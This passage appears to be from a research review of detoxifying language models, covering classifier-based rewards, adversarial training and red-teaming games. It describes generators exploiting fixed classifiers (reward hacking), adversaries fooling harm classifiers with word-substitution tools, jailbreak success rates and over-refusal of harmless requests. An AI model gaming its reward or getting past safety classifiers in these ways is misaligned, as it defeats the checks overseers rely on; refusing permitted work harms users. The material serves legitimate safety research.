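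Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. The original GPT-2 scored 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored about the same.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they make a model look more toxic than the rate for a single reply does. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, GPT-2 would have a 0.48 probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 even if only 2.6% of its continuations were toxic. The results also depend on the number of continuations. Perspective API, which did the scoring, is another weakness. When the researchers checked 100 texts of each kind by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output.

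### Correcting the classifier's bias about identity groups

Toxicity classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention a frequently attacked group, such as "I'm a gay man", because words for these groups appear more often in abuse than elsewhere in the training data. A generator rewarded for avoiding high toxicity scores therefore learns to produce such sentences less often. Suppose a classifier gives two harmless sentences different probabilities of being harmless, 0.3 for one about a gay man and 0.95 for one about the weather. With $b = 0.1$, the penalised solution makes the first sentence about 100,000 times rarer relative to the second than it was before training.

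In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to correct the bias before using the classifier as a reward. Using a collection of 1.8 million comments, they trained one network simultaneously to recognise toxicity, name its type, and identify any gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation mentioned. Representing "mentions Muslims" and "is toxic" as separate facts is meant to make the network less likely to confuse them. The network found 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a classifier trained on toxicity alone, and 89% of its toxic labels were correct, compared with 83%.

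They then trained GPT-2 with PPO on the toxicity score and a KL penalty. The penalty's weight rose when the model had moved further than a set distance from the original and fell when it had not. With 20 continuations per prompt, the probabilities of toxicity were as follows.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Further ordinary training on clean text | 0.45 | 0.14 |
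| Trained on the classifier's scores | 0.04 | 0.005 |

This effect was far larger than that of ordinary training on clean text. The probability also fell for prompts that mention particular groups, from 0.45 to 0.02 for African Americans and from 0.37 to 0.03 for Asian Americans. Perplexity stayed close to the original for most groups, but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion.

It is unclear how much of this came from correcting the bias, because Faal and colleagues did not train a second generator on the uncorrected classifier. They also reported accuracy only for all comments together, so we can't tell whether false alarms about minority groups fell. Every evaluation was automatic, and both the scorer and the data behind the reward came from Jigsaw.

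When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the text became incoherent. One prompt about a woman being "full" of something led to the nontoxic output "The Government has said that the Recomm Recomm Recomm".

### When low scores stop meaning less harm

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind examined how meaningful very low toxicity scores are. They tried three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first removed documents with high Perspective API scores from the training data. The second generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated below a toxicity threshold, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The third used a classifier to steer the model's internal activations during generation. None of these methods trains a generator on a reward, so they fall outside the three designs,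 but they also optimize against a fixed classifier.

Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter cut the automatically measured probability of toxicity from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but they increasingly disagreed with the remaining high scores. After strong intervention, most continuations that Perspective API rated as likely to be toxic were false alarms. Among the high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might then only stop the model from using the word.

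The losses were also uneven. Welbl and colleagues measured them by checking how well each filtered model predicted existing text about or by different groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but filtering the training data made it worse at predicting those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and its predictions for that group worsened the most after filtering. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African-American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

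Perspective API also rated continuations of African-American English tweets as toxic more often than continuations of tweets in the other dialect, both before and after filtering. Human raters, however, found about the same amount of toxicity for both dialects.

Even these measurements can understate the damage. Suppose a filter accepts every text with at least 1% probability but wrongly rejects 99% of texts about actresses. Those texts could become up to 100 times rarer in the output, yet the average loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most $\log(100)/100$, or about 0.05. Welbl and colleagues prove this bound for output filters and warn that a small change in loss is therefore weak evidence of fairness. A generator trained to the $b = 1$ solution has the same problem, because it writes exactly what a filter based on the score would let through.

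### Rewriting toxic text with a larger model

By 2025 researchers were applying the same approach to models with seven or eight billion parameters. GEM, the method in *Text Detoxification*, uses a fixed classifier to train a model to rewrite toxic posts. Melnyk and colleagues had approached the same task in 2018 with a classifier that kept learning. GEM's reward is the sum of the classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic and a measure of how closely the rewrite matches the original in meaning. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

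Training begins with one fifth of the available human rewrites, excluding any that differed too much from the original. GRPO then compares four of the model's own rewrites of each toxic sentence, so this stage needs no human rewrites.

The first stage was necessary, partly because of earlier safety training. Llama 3.1, a chat model from Meta, refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences when simply asked. After reward training without the human examples, it still refused 99. An independent classifier rated 96.0% of the rewrites non-toxic after both stages, compared with 86.1% for a version trained only on the full set of human rewrites. Similarity to the original was nearly unchanged, but the share of rewrites judged grammatical by an automatic test fell from 93.1% to 88.4%.

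The model's rewrites scored higher than the human ones, 69.6 to 65.4, on a measure that multiplies non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. The reward trained the model on measures closely related to two of those three components, and no human judged the results, so the higher score doesn't show that the model writes better than people. On a noisier collection with web addresses, usernames and emojis, only 71.0% of the rewrites passed as non-toxic. *Text Detoxification* also acknowledges weak results on implicit toxicity, which its training data hardly covered.

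### A model that judges its own replies

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, did not use a separate classifier. They had noticed that chat models often identify a request as harmful but answer it anyway. They tested a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around safety training. The model identified every request as harmful but resisted only 21% of them.

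SDGO uses a model's ability to judge harm, which is the stronger ability, to train its ability to answer safely. The model answers a request, then judges both the request and its answer. A safe answer gets a reward of 1 if the request was harmful and 0.5 if it was harmless, while a harmful answer gets −1 or −0.5 respectively. The model also judges whether a safe answer suits the request, and if it doesn't, the sign of the reward flips. This is meant to stop the model from refusing everything. A KL penalty again limits how far training changes the model.

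SDGO trains the model for three rounds, and the judge in each round is the model from the end of the previous one. SDGO falls between designs 2 and 3 because the judge changes but no new labels correct it. If the model classifies dangerous chemical advice as safe, training will reward it for giving that advice.

On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 81% to 0%. In a second test, which used new harmful requests and some jailbreaks absent from training, it fell from 51% to 3%. Ordinary training on safe answers from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowered the success rate to 6% in both tests. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed little. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, rose from 2% to 6%, compared with 17% after the ordinary training. These results concern dangerous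 requests more than toxic language, and an automatic judge decided which attacks had succeeded.

### How a fixed classifier gets exploited

A classifier that correctly scores nearly everything its generator writes at first can still be a poor guide by the end of training. Suppose the generator initially also writes V, a veiled insult, once in 1,000 texts, which reduces H to 19.9%. The classifier misses the insult and scores V at 0.999, slightly above C. The table applies the same formula as before.

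| Penalty weight | H | V | All harmful output | Average classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.9% | 0.1% | 20.0% | 0.755 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 1.45% | 0.920 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.942 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.988 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.999 |

As the penalty weakens, harmful text falls to almost none of the output and then rises to most of it. The average score rises throughout, so anyone looking only at the score would choose the last row. At the start of training, the classifier's error on V affects one text in 1,000, so an accuracy test would barely detect it. Training then pushes the generator towards high-scoring texts, which can include texts that the classifier scores too highly by mistake.

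The KL penalty works well against text that the original model would almost never write. "Recomm Recomm Recomm" is so improbable under GPT-2 that only an enormous reward could outweigh the penalty. But V is a fluent sentence that the original model already writes 0.1% of the time, and the penalty measures distance from that model, not harm. No value of $b$ brings V below its starting rate, since even an infinite penalty only returns the original model.

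A penalty can also permit more change than it appears to. Faal and colleagues set a target KL divergence of 18 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If that target applies to a whole continuation, the generator could meet it even if everything it wrote came from a set of texts that the original model produced only once in $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, attempts. Such a set could include a good deal of harmful text.

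In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov observed the rise and fall in practice, though in creative writing and not in harmful text. They trained a large judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had won more votes and treated it as the reference. They then trained smaller judges to imitate its choices. A language model wrote pairs of stories, a small fixed judge chose between them, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judges were also language models, and some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

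When the writer and the reasoning judge each had four billion parameters, the reference judge's Elo rating of the stories rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version of the writer would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. Training had raised the small judge's agreement with the reference judge from 60% to about 83% on human-written stories. Yet its writer finished below one trained by the same judge without that training, which ended at 542.

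Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on human-written stories, but they produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons and smaller falls afterwards. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will work as the writer changes. Under a reasoning judge, the eight-billion-parameter writer peaked earlier than the smaller ones, at around step 130 compared with step 320 for the four-billion-parameter writer. More capable writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. At the peak of one run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, so a high rating did not guarantee variety.

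The reference judge is a model with its own biases, and no people rated the stories, so some of the fall could reflect those biases rather than worse writing.

Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the weakest gave the best stories by the reference rating, with a peak of 1,122 against 357 for the strongest in the main comparison. This may be consistent with the table, where harmful output also falls at first as the penalty weakens. The strongest penalty probably kept the writer too close to its starting point to improve much, and perhaps none of the five was weak enough for quality to start falling.

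Finding that point requires a measure other than the classifier's score, such as human labels on a sample of the generator's latest output. Those labels can also be used to update the classifier, as in design 3.

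## Using adversaries to find what the classifier and generator get wrong, 2021 to 2026

In an ordinary GAN, a program can label millions of examples for the discriminator without anyone reading them, because each label depends only on whether the text came from the corpus or the generator. The classifier in Design 3 has to learn whether new text is harmful, which can't be determined from the text's origin. Either a person has to read the text or another model has to judge it, and that model makes mistakes of its own.

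Finding a mistake by labelling accepted texts becomes more expensive as the system improves. If one in every 30,000 texts the classifier accepts is harmful, reviewers have to read about 30,000 to find one mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in 2022 that this would cost about $10,000. Writing texts to fool the classifier is far cheaper. Redwood's contractors, helped by software, needed about 13 minutes, or $8, to write a harmful text that its first classifier accepted.

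### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2021 Redwood set out to build a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth without introducing a physical injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Redwood chose a harm that most people can recognise so that it could aim for a very low failure rate. The task was practice for systems in which a single failure would be a catastrophe.

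Redwood planned to train a harm classifier first and have the generator try again until the classifier accepted a continuation. It would then train the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. This second step would have been design 2, or design 3 if the classifier had kept learning at the same time. Redwood dropped it, reasoning that its main benefit would be to save the computation spent on rejected continuations. The experiment in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) therefore covers only the classifier's half of design 3.

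The generator was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on fan fiction. The classifier had 304 million parameters. It was trained on labelled continuations, then retrained after each of three rounds of adversarial examples.

| Source of training examples | Number | Share labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story continuations | 166,210 | 10% |
| Round 1: contractors write examples by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
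| Round 2: GPT-3 paraphrases the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Round 3: contractors rewrite stories with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors could submit an example only if they believed it described an injury and the classifier gave that a probability below 5%. In the third round, the tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

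Even with these rules, labellers found an injury in fewer than half of the handwritten examples. Adversaries find a classifier's mistakes efficiently, but the texts that fool it tend to be ambiguous. People disagree about them too, so the labels on these texts are less reliable. On the final test sets, pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary continuations and 10.2% of adversarial ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
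|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated share of accepted continuations with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

About 2.4% of the continuations in the ordinary test set contained an injury, so filtering cut the rate roughly 800-fold even before the adversarial rounds. Most of the reduction came from a strict threshold, which rejected any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones, preferring them in 49.4% of comparisons.

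The adversarial rounds made no measurable difference to the failure rate on ordinary stories. The change from 0.0030% to 0.0022% is well within the margin of error, because each classifier missed only two injuries. Even this imprecise measurement required labelling 100,033 continuations at least twice each. The rounds did make the classifier more resistant to deliberate attack, and finding a failure took about twice as long. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that contractors had written against earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that retraining had fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

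These failure rates might not hold for a generator trained on the classifier's score. If the classifier accepts half of the continuations for a prompt, trying again after each rejection makes every accepted continuation twice as likely, including any that describe an injury the classifier missed. Redwood's program stopped after 100 attempts, so no continuation could become more than 100 times as likely. Training on the score has no such limit. In the earlier example with a fixed classifier, it raised a veiled insult from 0.1% of the output to 98.8%.

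Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the contractors with a language model trained by PPO. No automatic rule could determine whether the model had really written an injury, so they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the model for texts on which the two disagreed. Often the disagreement came from a false alarm about a harmless text rather than a missed injury. The model also suffered from mode collapse. More generally, they point out that if a language model could reliably detect the classifier's errors, researchers could use it to build a better classifier, whose errors the adversary could no longer reliably detect.

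Redwood's researchers later said that their original announcement had been too positive. In a follow-up test with the threshold set at 50%, far looser than the one they used for filtering, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although about two-thirds of the rewrites described an injury. The researchers concluded that their small model had failed to fit the adversarial examples. One of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

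The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' rewrites. They had updated the classifier only once during the third round, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. Retraining after many small batches would have forced the contractors to find new tricks, and would have been closer to co-training. The researchers also wished they had trained the generator after all and counted only vividly described injuries. Because they counted other injuries too, the classifier could fail simply through poor comprehension of the story.

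### Cheaper labels

In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the difficult examples but still relied on people for the labels. Their judge classified prompts instead of finished text. It had to separate requests that a chatbot should not answer from merely contentious ones, such as a question about the benefits of genetic engineering.

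The judge was Ada, a small OpenAI model, and it started with 150 labelled prompts, half of them problematic. GPT-3.5 then acted as the adversary for five rounds. In each round it wrote 50 prompts, a person labelled them, and the judge trained on them. GPT-3.5 was given problematic prompts that the judge had wrongly passed and had to write similar ones on other subjects. Only the judge's weights changed, so any improvement in GPT-3.5 came from having more successful examples to imitate.

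Accuracy on a held-out test set rose from 80.0% to 94.4% after one round and 98.1% after five. GPT-4 scored 85.0%. But the test set had only 100 prompts, so the last four rounds corrected about four of them, which could easily be chance. The published figures of 94.4% and 98.1% also don't fit a test of 100 prompts, where every score would be a whole percentage. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be unfair, because O'Neill and colleagues describe the problematic test prompts as ones that GPT-4 had failed to detect.

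It is also unclear how much the adversary contributed, because the 250 new prompts more than doubled the training data and the experiment did not include a judge trained on 250 extra prompts from an ordinary source. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's prompts lacked variety, perhaps because it kept returning to approaches that had already worked. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, the judge was right only 59% of the time. Further training on 5,000 of those comments raised this to 88%, compared with 82% for a version of Ada that had not learned from the prompts first.

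Anthropic took people out of most of the labelling. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Language models generated examples of each kind, so the labels came with the text, much as they do in a GAN, but the labels are only as good as the models' grasp of the rules. The resulting classifiers screen both the user's prompts and the chatbot's output, and the output classifier can stop a reply partway through. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts to get past an early version, nobody found a single strategy that made the guarded model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded one. A later version refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic has since deployed such classifiers with its public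 models. Like Redwood's filter, they block harmful text without teaching the generator to stop writing it.

### Games between a prompt writer and a responder

An adversary can also look for mistakes in the generator. A well-behaved chatbot rarely gives harmful replies to ordinary prompts, so policy-gradient training has few examples to penalise. A second model, the prompt writer, can learn to write prompts that often lead to harmful replies. The generator, or responder, then trains on those prompts.

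Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, used an objective that looks much like the one for a GAN. If the prompt writer $\mu$ produces a prompt $x$ and the responder $\pi$ produces a reply $y$, the game is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) - R_{\text{div}}(x) \,\big]$$

The reward $r$ is a toxicity classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is safe. $R_{\text{div}}$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The responder is trained to raise the total and the prompt writer to lower it, so the prompt writer is rewarded for unsafe replies and for novel prompts. The two models take turns training with PPO.

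Without the novelty term, the prompt writer would do best by finding the most damaging prompt and repeating it, and the responder would learn to handle little else. Zheng and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, play averaged over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. But the game rewards only safety, so a responder that refused every request would do very well. Zheng and colleagues left helpfulness for future work.

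In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum game makes the prompt writer's job too easy. The prompt writer can win by confusing the responder into writing gibberish, without either model learning anything about safety. Their system, AdvGame, uses a different set of rewards, and its prompt writer has to reword a harmful or harmless request without changing what it asks for.

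| Original request | The responder's reward favours | The prompt writer's reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | steering towards safe information | complying with the request |
| Harmless | complying with the request | steering towards safe information |

The prompt writer succeeds by making a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful, so it gains nothing by writing gibberish. The harmless requests also push the responder to stay useful. The prompt writer and the responder have separate parameters, whereas the self-play system in *Chasing Moving Targets* used one model in both roles. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing parameters because a model that can write harmful requests on demand is not safe to deploy.

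### Who judges the replies

In both games, the prompt writer and the responder train while the judge stays fixed. The prompt writer can expose the responder's weaknesses, but nothing corrects the judge's mistakes. These systems are therefore versions of design 2 with harder prompts.

The judge in AdvGame is a language model with 32 or 70 billion parameters, depending on the experiment, that compares two replies and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues also tried having it score each reply separately, then choosing the reply with the higher score. With separate scores, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, another test. Yet the rewards during training had looked better with separate scores. Rewards from different judging methods aren't strictly comparable, but this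 pattern would be expected if the models had learned to exploit the scores.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, did without a judge during training. They used a dataset in which people had already compared two replies to each prompt, preferring one, $y_+$, to the other, $y_-$. The prompt writer produces eight new versions of the prompt. The score of a version $x'$ is

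$$R(x') = \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x')}{\pi(y_+ \mid x')} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y_- \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x')}$$

where $\pi$ is the current responder and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. Suppose a new wording makes the responder four times as likely to give the worse reply as the better one, and the original model twice as likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the value that worked best, the score is $\log 4 - 0.2 \log 2$, or about 1.25. The prompt writer trains to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one. The responder trains on the highest-scoring version, raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse.

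The method reuses human labels instead of buying new ones, and it mostly worked better than scoring prompts with a separate reward model. In tests on Mistral 7B, an independent classifier flagged 0.43% of replies as unsafe after training with this method, compared with 0.69% with the reward model and 5.88% before training. The method assumes that the better of two replies stays better when the prompt changes, which may not hold if the new wording changes the request. It also measures only how likely the responder is to give two existing replies, so a new kind of harmful reply could become more common without affecting the score.

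Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, took the training signal from the responder itself. Chat models often refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply when an attacker disguises it. In their method, one copy of the model, the student, replies to the disguised request, while a frozen copy, the teacher, receives the plain request. Training lowers the KL divergence of the student's next-token probabilities from the teacher's at every position in the student's reply.

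Suppose the student has begun to comply, and it gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that continues the answer and 0.1 to "but". Given the same opening, the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is $0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.8}$, or about 1.15, and it falls to zero if the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Every round of training generates new attacks against the latest student, and a harmfulness judge selects which replies to train on.

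The usual alternative is to train the model to give a standard refusal to each attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that this can leave a gap, because the model only learns what to write after the opening words of a refusal. Two models could have the same training loss even if one always corrected itself after starting to comply and the other never did. In their tests, a model trained on standard refusals often continued a harmful answer after its first few words. The student in the new method was more likely to correct itself at every opening length they tested.

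The teacher limits what this method can fix. If the model doesn't refuse a plain request by default, the teacher can receive an extra instruction that the request is harmful and must be refused. The student doesn't receive this instruction, so it can learn to refuse requests that the original model would not have refused. Akhondzadeh and colleagues leave out any request that the teacher still answers, because the student would learn from the harmful answer.

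### Does the prompt writer need to learn?

Updating a second model complicates training, so it should produce better results than a fixed set of prompts or a prompt writer that never improves. Three of the studies tested whether it does. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Study and test | Fixed prompts or prompt writer | Prompt writer that keeps learning |
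|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, human-written attacks | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, plain harmful requests | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| Paulus and colleagues, HarmBench | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Paulus and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 16.6% | 8.5% |

The prompt writer that learns helped every time, though only negligibly on HarmBench. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain depended on the novelty term. Without it, the success rate was 9.3%, only slightly higher than with fixed prompts.

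In AdvGame, comparing replies in pairs made more difference than the adversary did. So did generating the training examples with a running average of each model's recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. When Paulus and colleagues used the newest versions instead, the attack success rate rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. A poorly stabilised game can therefore do much worse than training against a fixed adversary.

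The gains also carried over to attacks not used in training. Paulus and colleagues ran three automated attacks directly against their trained version of Qwen2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model. Two of them write readable prompts, and their success rates fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The third searches for strings of tokens that need not make sense, and it still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. AdvGame's prompt writer produces only readable text, so the responder was not trained against such strings.

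### Refusing harmless requests

Redwood could tolerate rejecting a quarter of harmless continuations because the generator could always write another. But a chatbot that refuses a harmless question gives the user no answer, so a fair test of these games also has to count such refusals.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training more than doubled Mistral 7B's refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 20.0% to 40.9%, while the share of unsafe replies fell by about five percentage points. Ordinary training on the same human preferences had already raised refusals to 29.3%, with 2.1% of replies unsafe. General ability suffered less, falling from 6.78 to 6.59 out of 10 on a test of conversation and reasoning. For Llama 3, which had already been through more safety training, the adversarial and ordinary versions had the same rates of unsafe replies (1.34%) and false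 refusals (45.6%), but the adversarial version resisted some attacks better.

AdvGame rewards the responder for answering harmless requests, and this largely worked with Qwen2.5. After training, the model complied with 94.4% of harmless requests worded like attacks, down from 100%, and with 81.2% of plainly worded harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 82.4%. Its knowledge score did not change, and its score on a test of difficult user requests rose from 55.5 to 61.3. Llama 3.1 fared worse, with compliance on harmless requests worded like attacks falling from 98.8% to 69.9%, although compliance on the plainly worded ones rose slightly. One family of attacks still succeeded against Llama 42.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% before training.

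Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by also training on ordinary conversations. For these, the student and teacher receive the same prompt, so the loss penalises any drift from the model's original behaviour. They report fewer successful attacks on two models than with the best earlier defence, and little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. However, the trained models still refused too many harmless requests.

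## Training large language models together with a discriminator, 2023 to 2026

In the text GANs of 2016 to 2018, both networks were small and learned almost everything from a single corpus. Since 2023, several groups have returned to design 1 with pre-trained language models in both roles, as TextGAIL had done on a small scale in 2020. A pre-trained generator already writes fluent text, so the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and its own pre-training helps it find them.

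Policy-gradient training has also become routine. Chatbot developers use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between replies and scores the generator's new replies. The standard software already samples replies, scores them and updates the generator. A researcher can turn this into a GAN mainly by continuing to train the reward model alongside the generator.

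### Two attempts from 2023

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, called their version RLGAF, for reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback. The reference corpus is a set of prompts with expert answers. The discriminator $D$ learns to output 1 for an expert answer and 0 for a generated one. In the main version, the generator $\pi$ trains with PPO to maximise

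$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(x_{\text{pre}})\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the generator's answer and $\pi_0$ the model before this training. The $\beta$ term is a KL penalty, and the $\gamma$ term continues ordinary training on general text $x_{\text{pre}}$. The generator never trains on the expert answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues hoped this would stop it from copying their surface form, such as answering "not sure" to questions it could answer.

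The experiments were small. With a simpler policy gradient, the smallest GPT-2 learned to answer questions briefly, as the corpus did, but its answers made less sense than the original model's. In a test of whether the method could control content, a GPT-2 model wrote positive film reviews for eight of ten prompts. However, the real reviews shown to the discriminator included negative ones, so learning to tell real reviews from generated ones would not by itself favour positive ones. Many of the outputs contained stray symbols.

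The largest test used two versions of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. Human raters sorted the answers to 30 prompts into good, average and bad, and each step up or down counted as one point. RLGAF changed the total by between −1 and +5 points, RLHF by between −5 and +1, and ordinary training on expert answers by between −21 and −2. Moving every answer from bad to good would have earned 60 points, so even the best improvement was slight. A false answer could count as good if it was coherent. GPT-4 gave one RLGAF model −15 on the same prompts where the human raters had given it +4. These tests measured style, sentiment and coherence, so they do not show that RLGAF makes text less harmful.

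*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) came closer to the original proposal because its data concerned harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Its reward model $r$ and generator play the game

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{ref}}[r(x,y)]$$

The generator tries to raise the scores of its own answers, and the reward model tries to widen the gap between those scores and the scores of reference answers. One constraint keeps the generator close to its starting point. Another keeps the reward model consistent with human preferences. In practice, the reward model minimises

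$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) - r(x,y_{\text{gen}})\big)\big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The first term compares reference answers with generated ones, as in design 1. The second uses pairs in which a person preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$, so human judgements about harm still influence the scores. No one has to label the generator's new answers.

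The preferences came from Anthropic's Helpful & Harmless collection, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, and the generators had seven billion parameters. The adversarial comparisons raised the reward model's agreement with human choices from 63.0% to about 67%. Without the human preference term, agreement fell to 56.6%, and the reward model became too inaccurate to train a generator. A reward model that learns only where an answer came from can therefore stop matching human preferences.

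The strongest generator used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of higher-scoring answers relative to lower-scoring ones. This generator beat its starting model in 74.2% of comparisons, against 68.9% for DPO with the ordinary reward model, and each lost about 15% of comparisons. The experiment ran for only one round, so the reward model never adapted to the improved generator. A weaker method, which trains on the best of several sampled answers, ran for three rounds, and its advantage over the same method without adversarial training grew.

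The evaluators judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so more helpful answers could account for the whole gain. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* cautions that a model trained with the method may still produce harmful responses.

### Doing without a separate discriminator

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that needs no separate discriminator network because two versions of a language model already define a discriminator. If the new version gives a text a much higher probability than the old version did, that counts as evidence that the text came from the corpus.

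The derivation starts from the KL-penalised solution used in design 2. Suppose a discriminator gives answer $y$ the score $f(x,y)$, and the penalty for moving away from the current model $p_t$ has weight $\lambda$. The best next generator is then proportional to $p_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$. Chen and colleagues choose $f$ so that this solution is itself a language model $p$:

$$f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}$$

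Training $p$ to discriminate therefore also produces the next generator. With $y$ from the corpus and $y'$ from the current model, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(f(x,y') - f(x,y)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

At the start, $p$ equals $p_t$, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the corpus answer and halves that of the generated answer, the loss falls to 0.223 with $\lambda = 1$. After each round, the new model generates the answers for the next.

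The exact solution of one round is proportional to $p_t(y \mid x)\,\big(p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/p_t(y \mid x)\big)^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the corpus distribution. With other values, one round generally stops short of the corpus distribution or overshoots it, but it still removes every sentence that the corpus lacks, both harmless ones and harmful ones like H in the four-sentence example. A real round uses only a sample. Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 answers in the first round, which would include about 50 harmful answers if the model produced them at a rate of one in 1,000, and probably none if the rate were one in a million.

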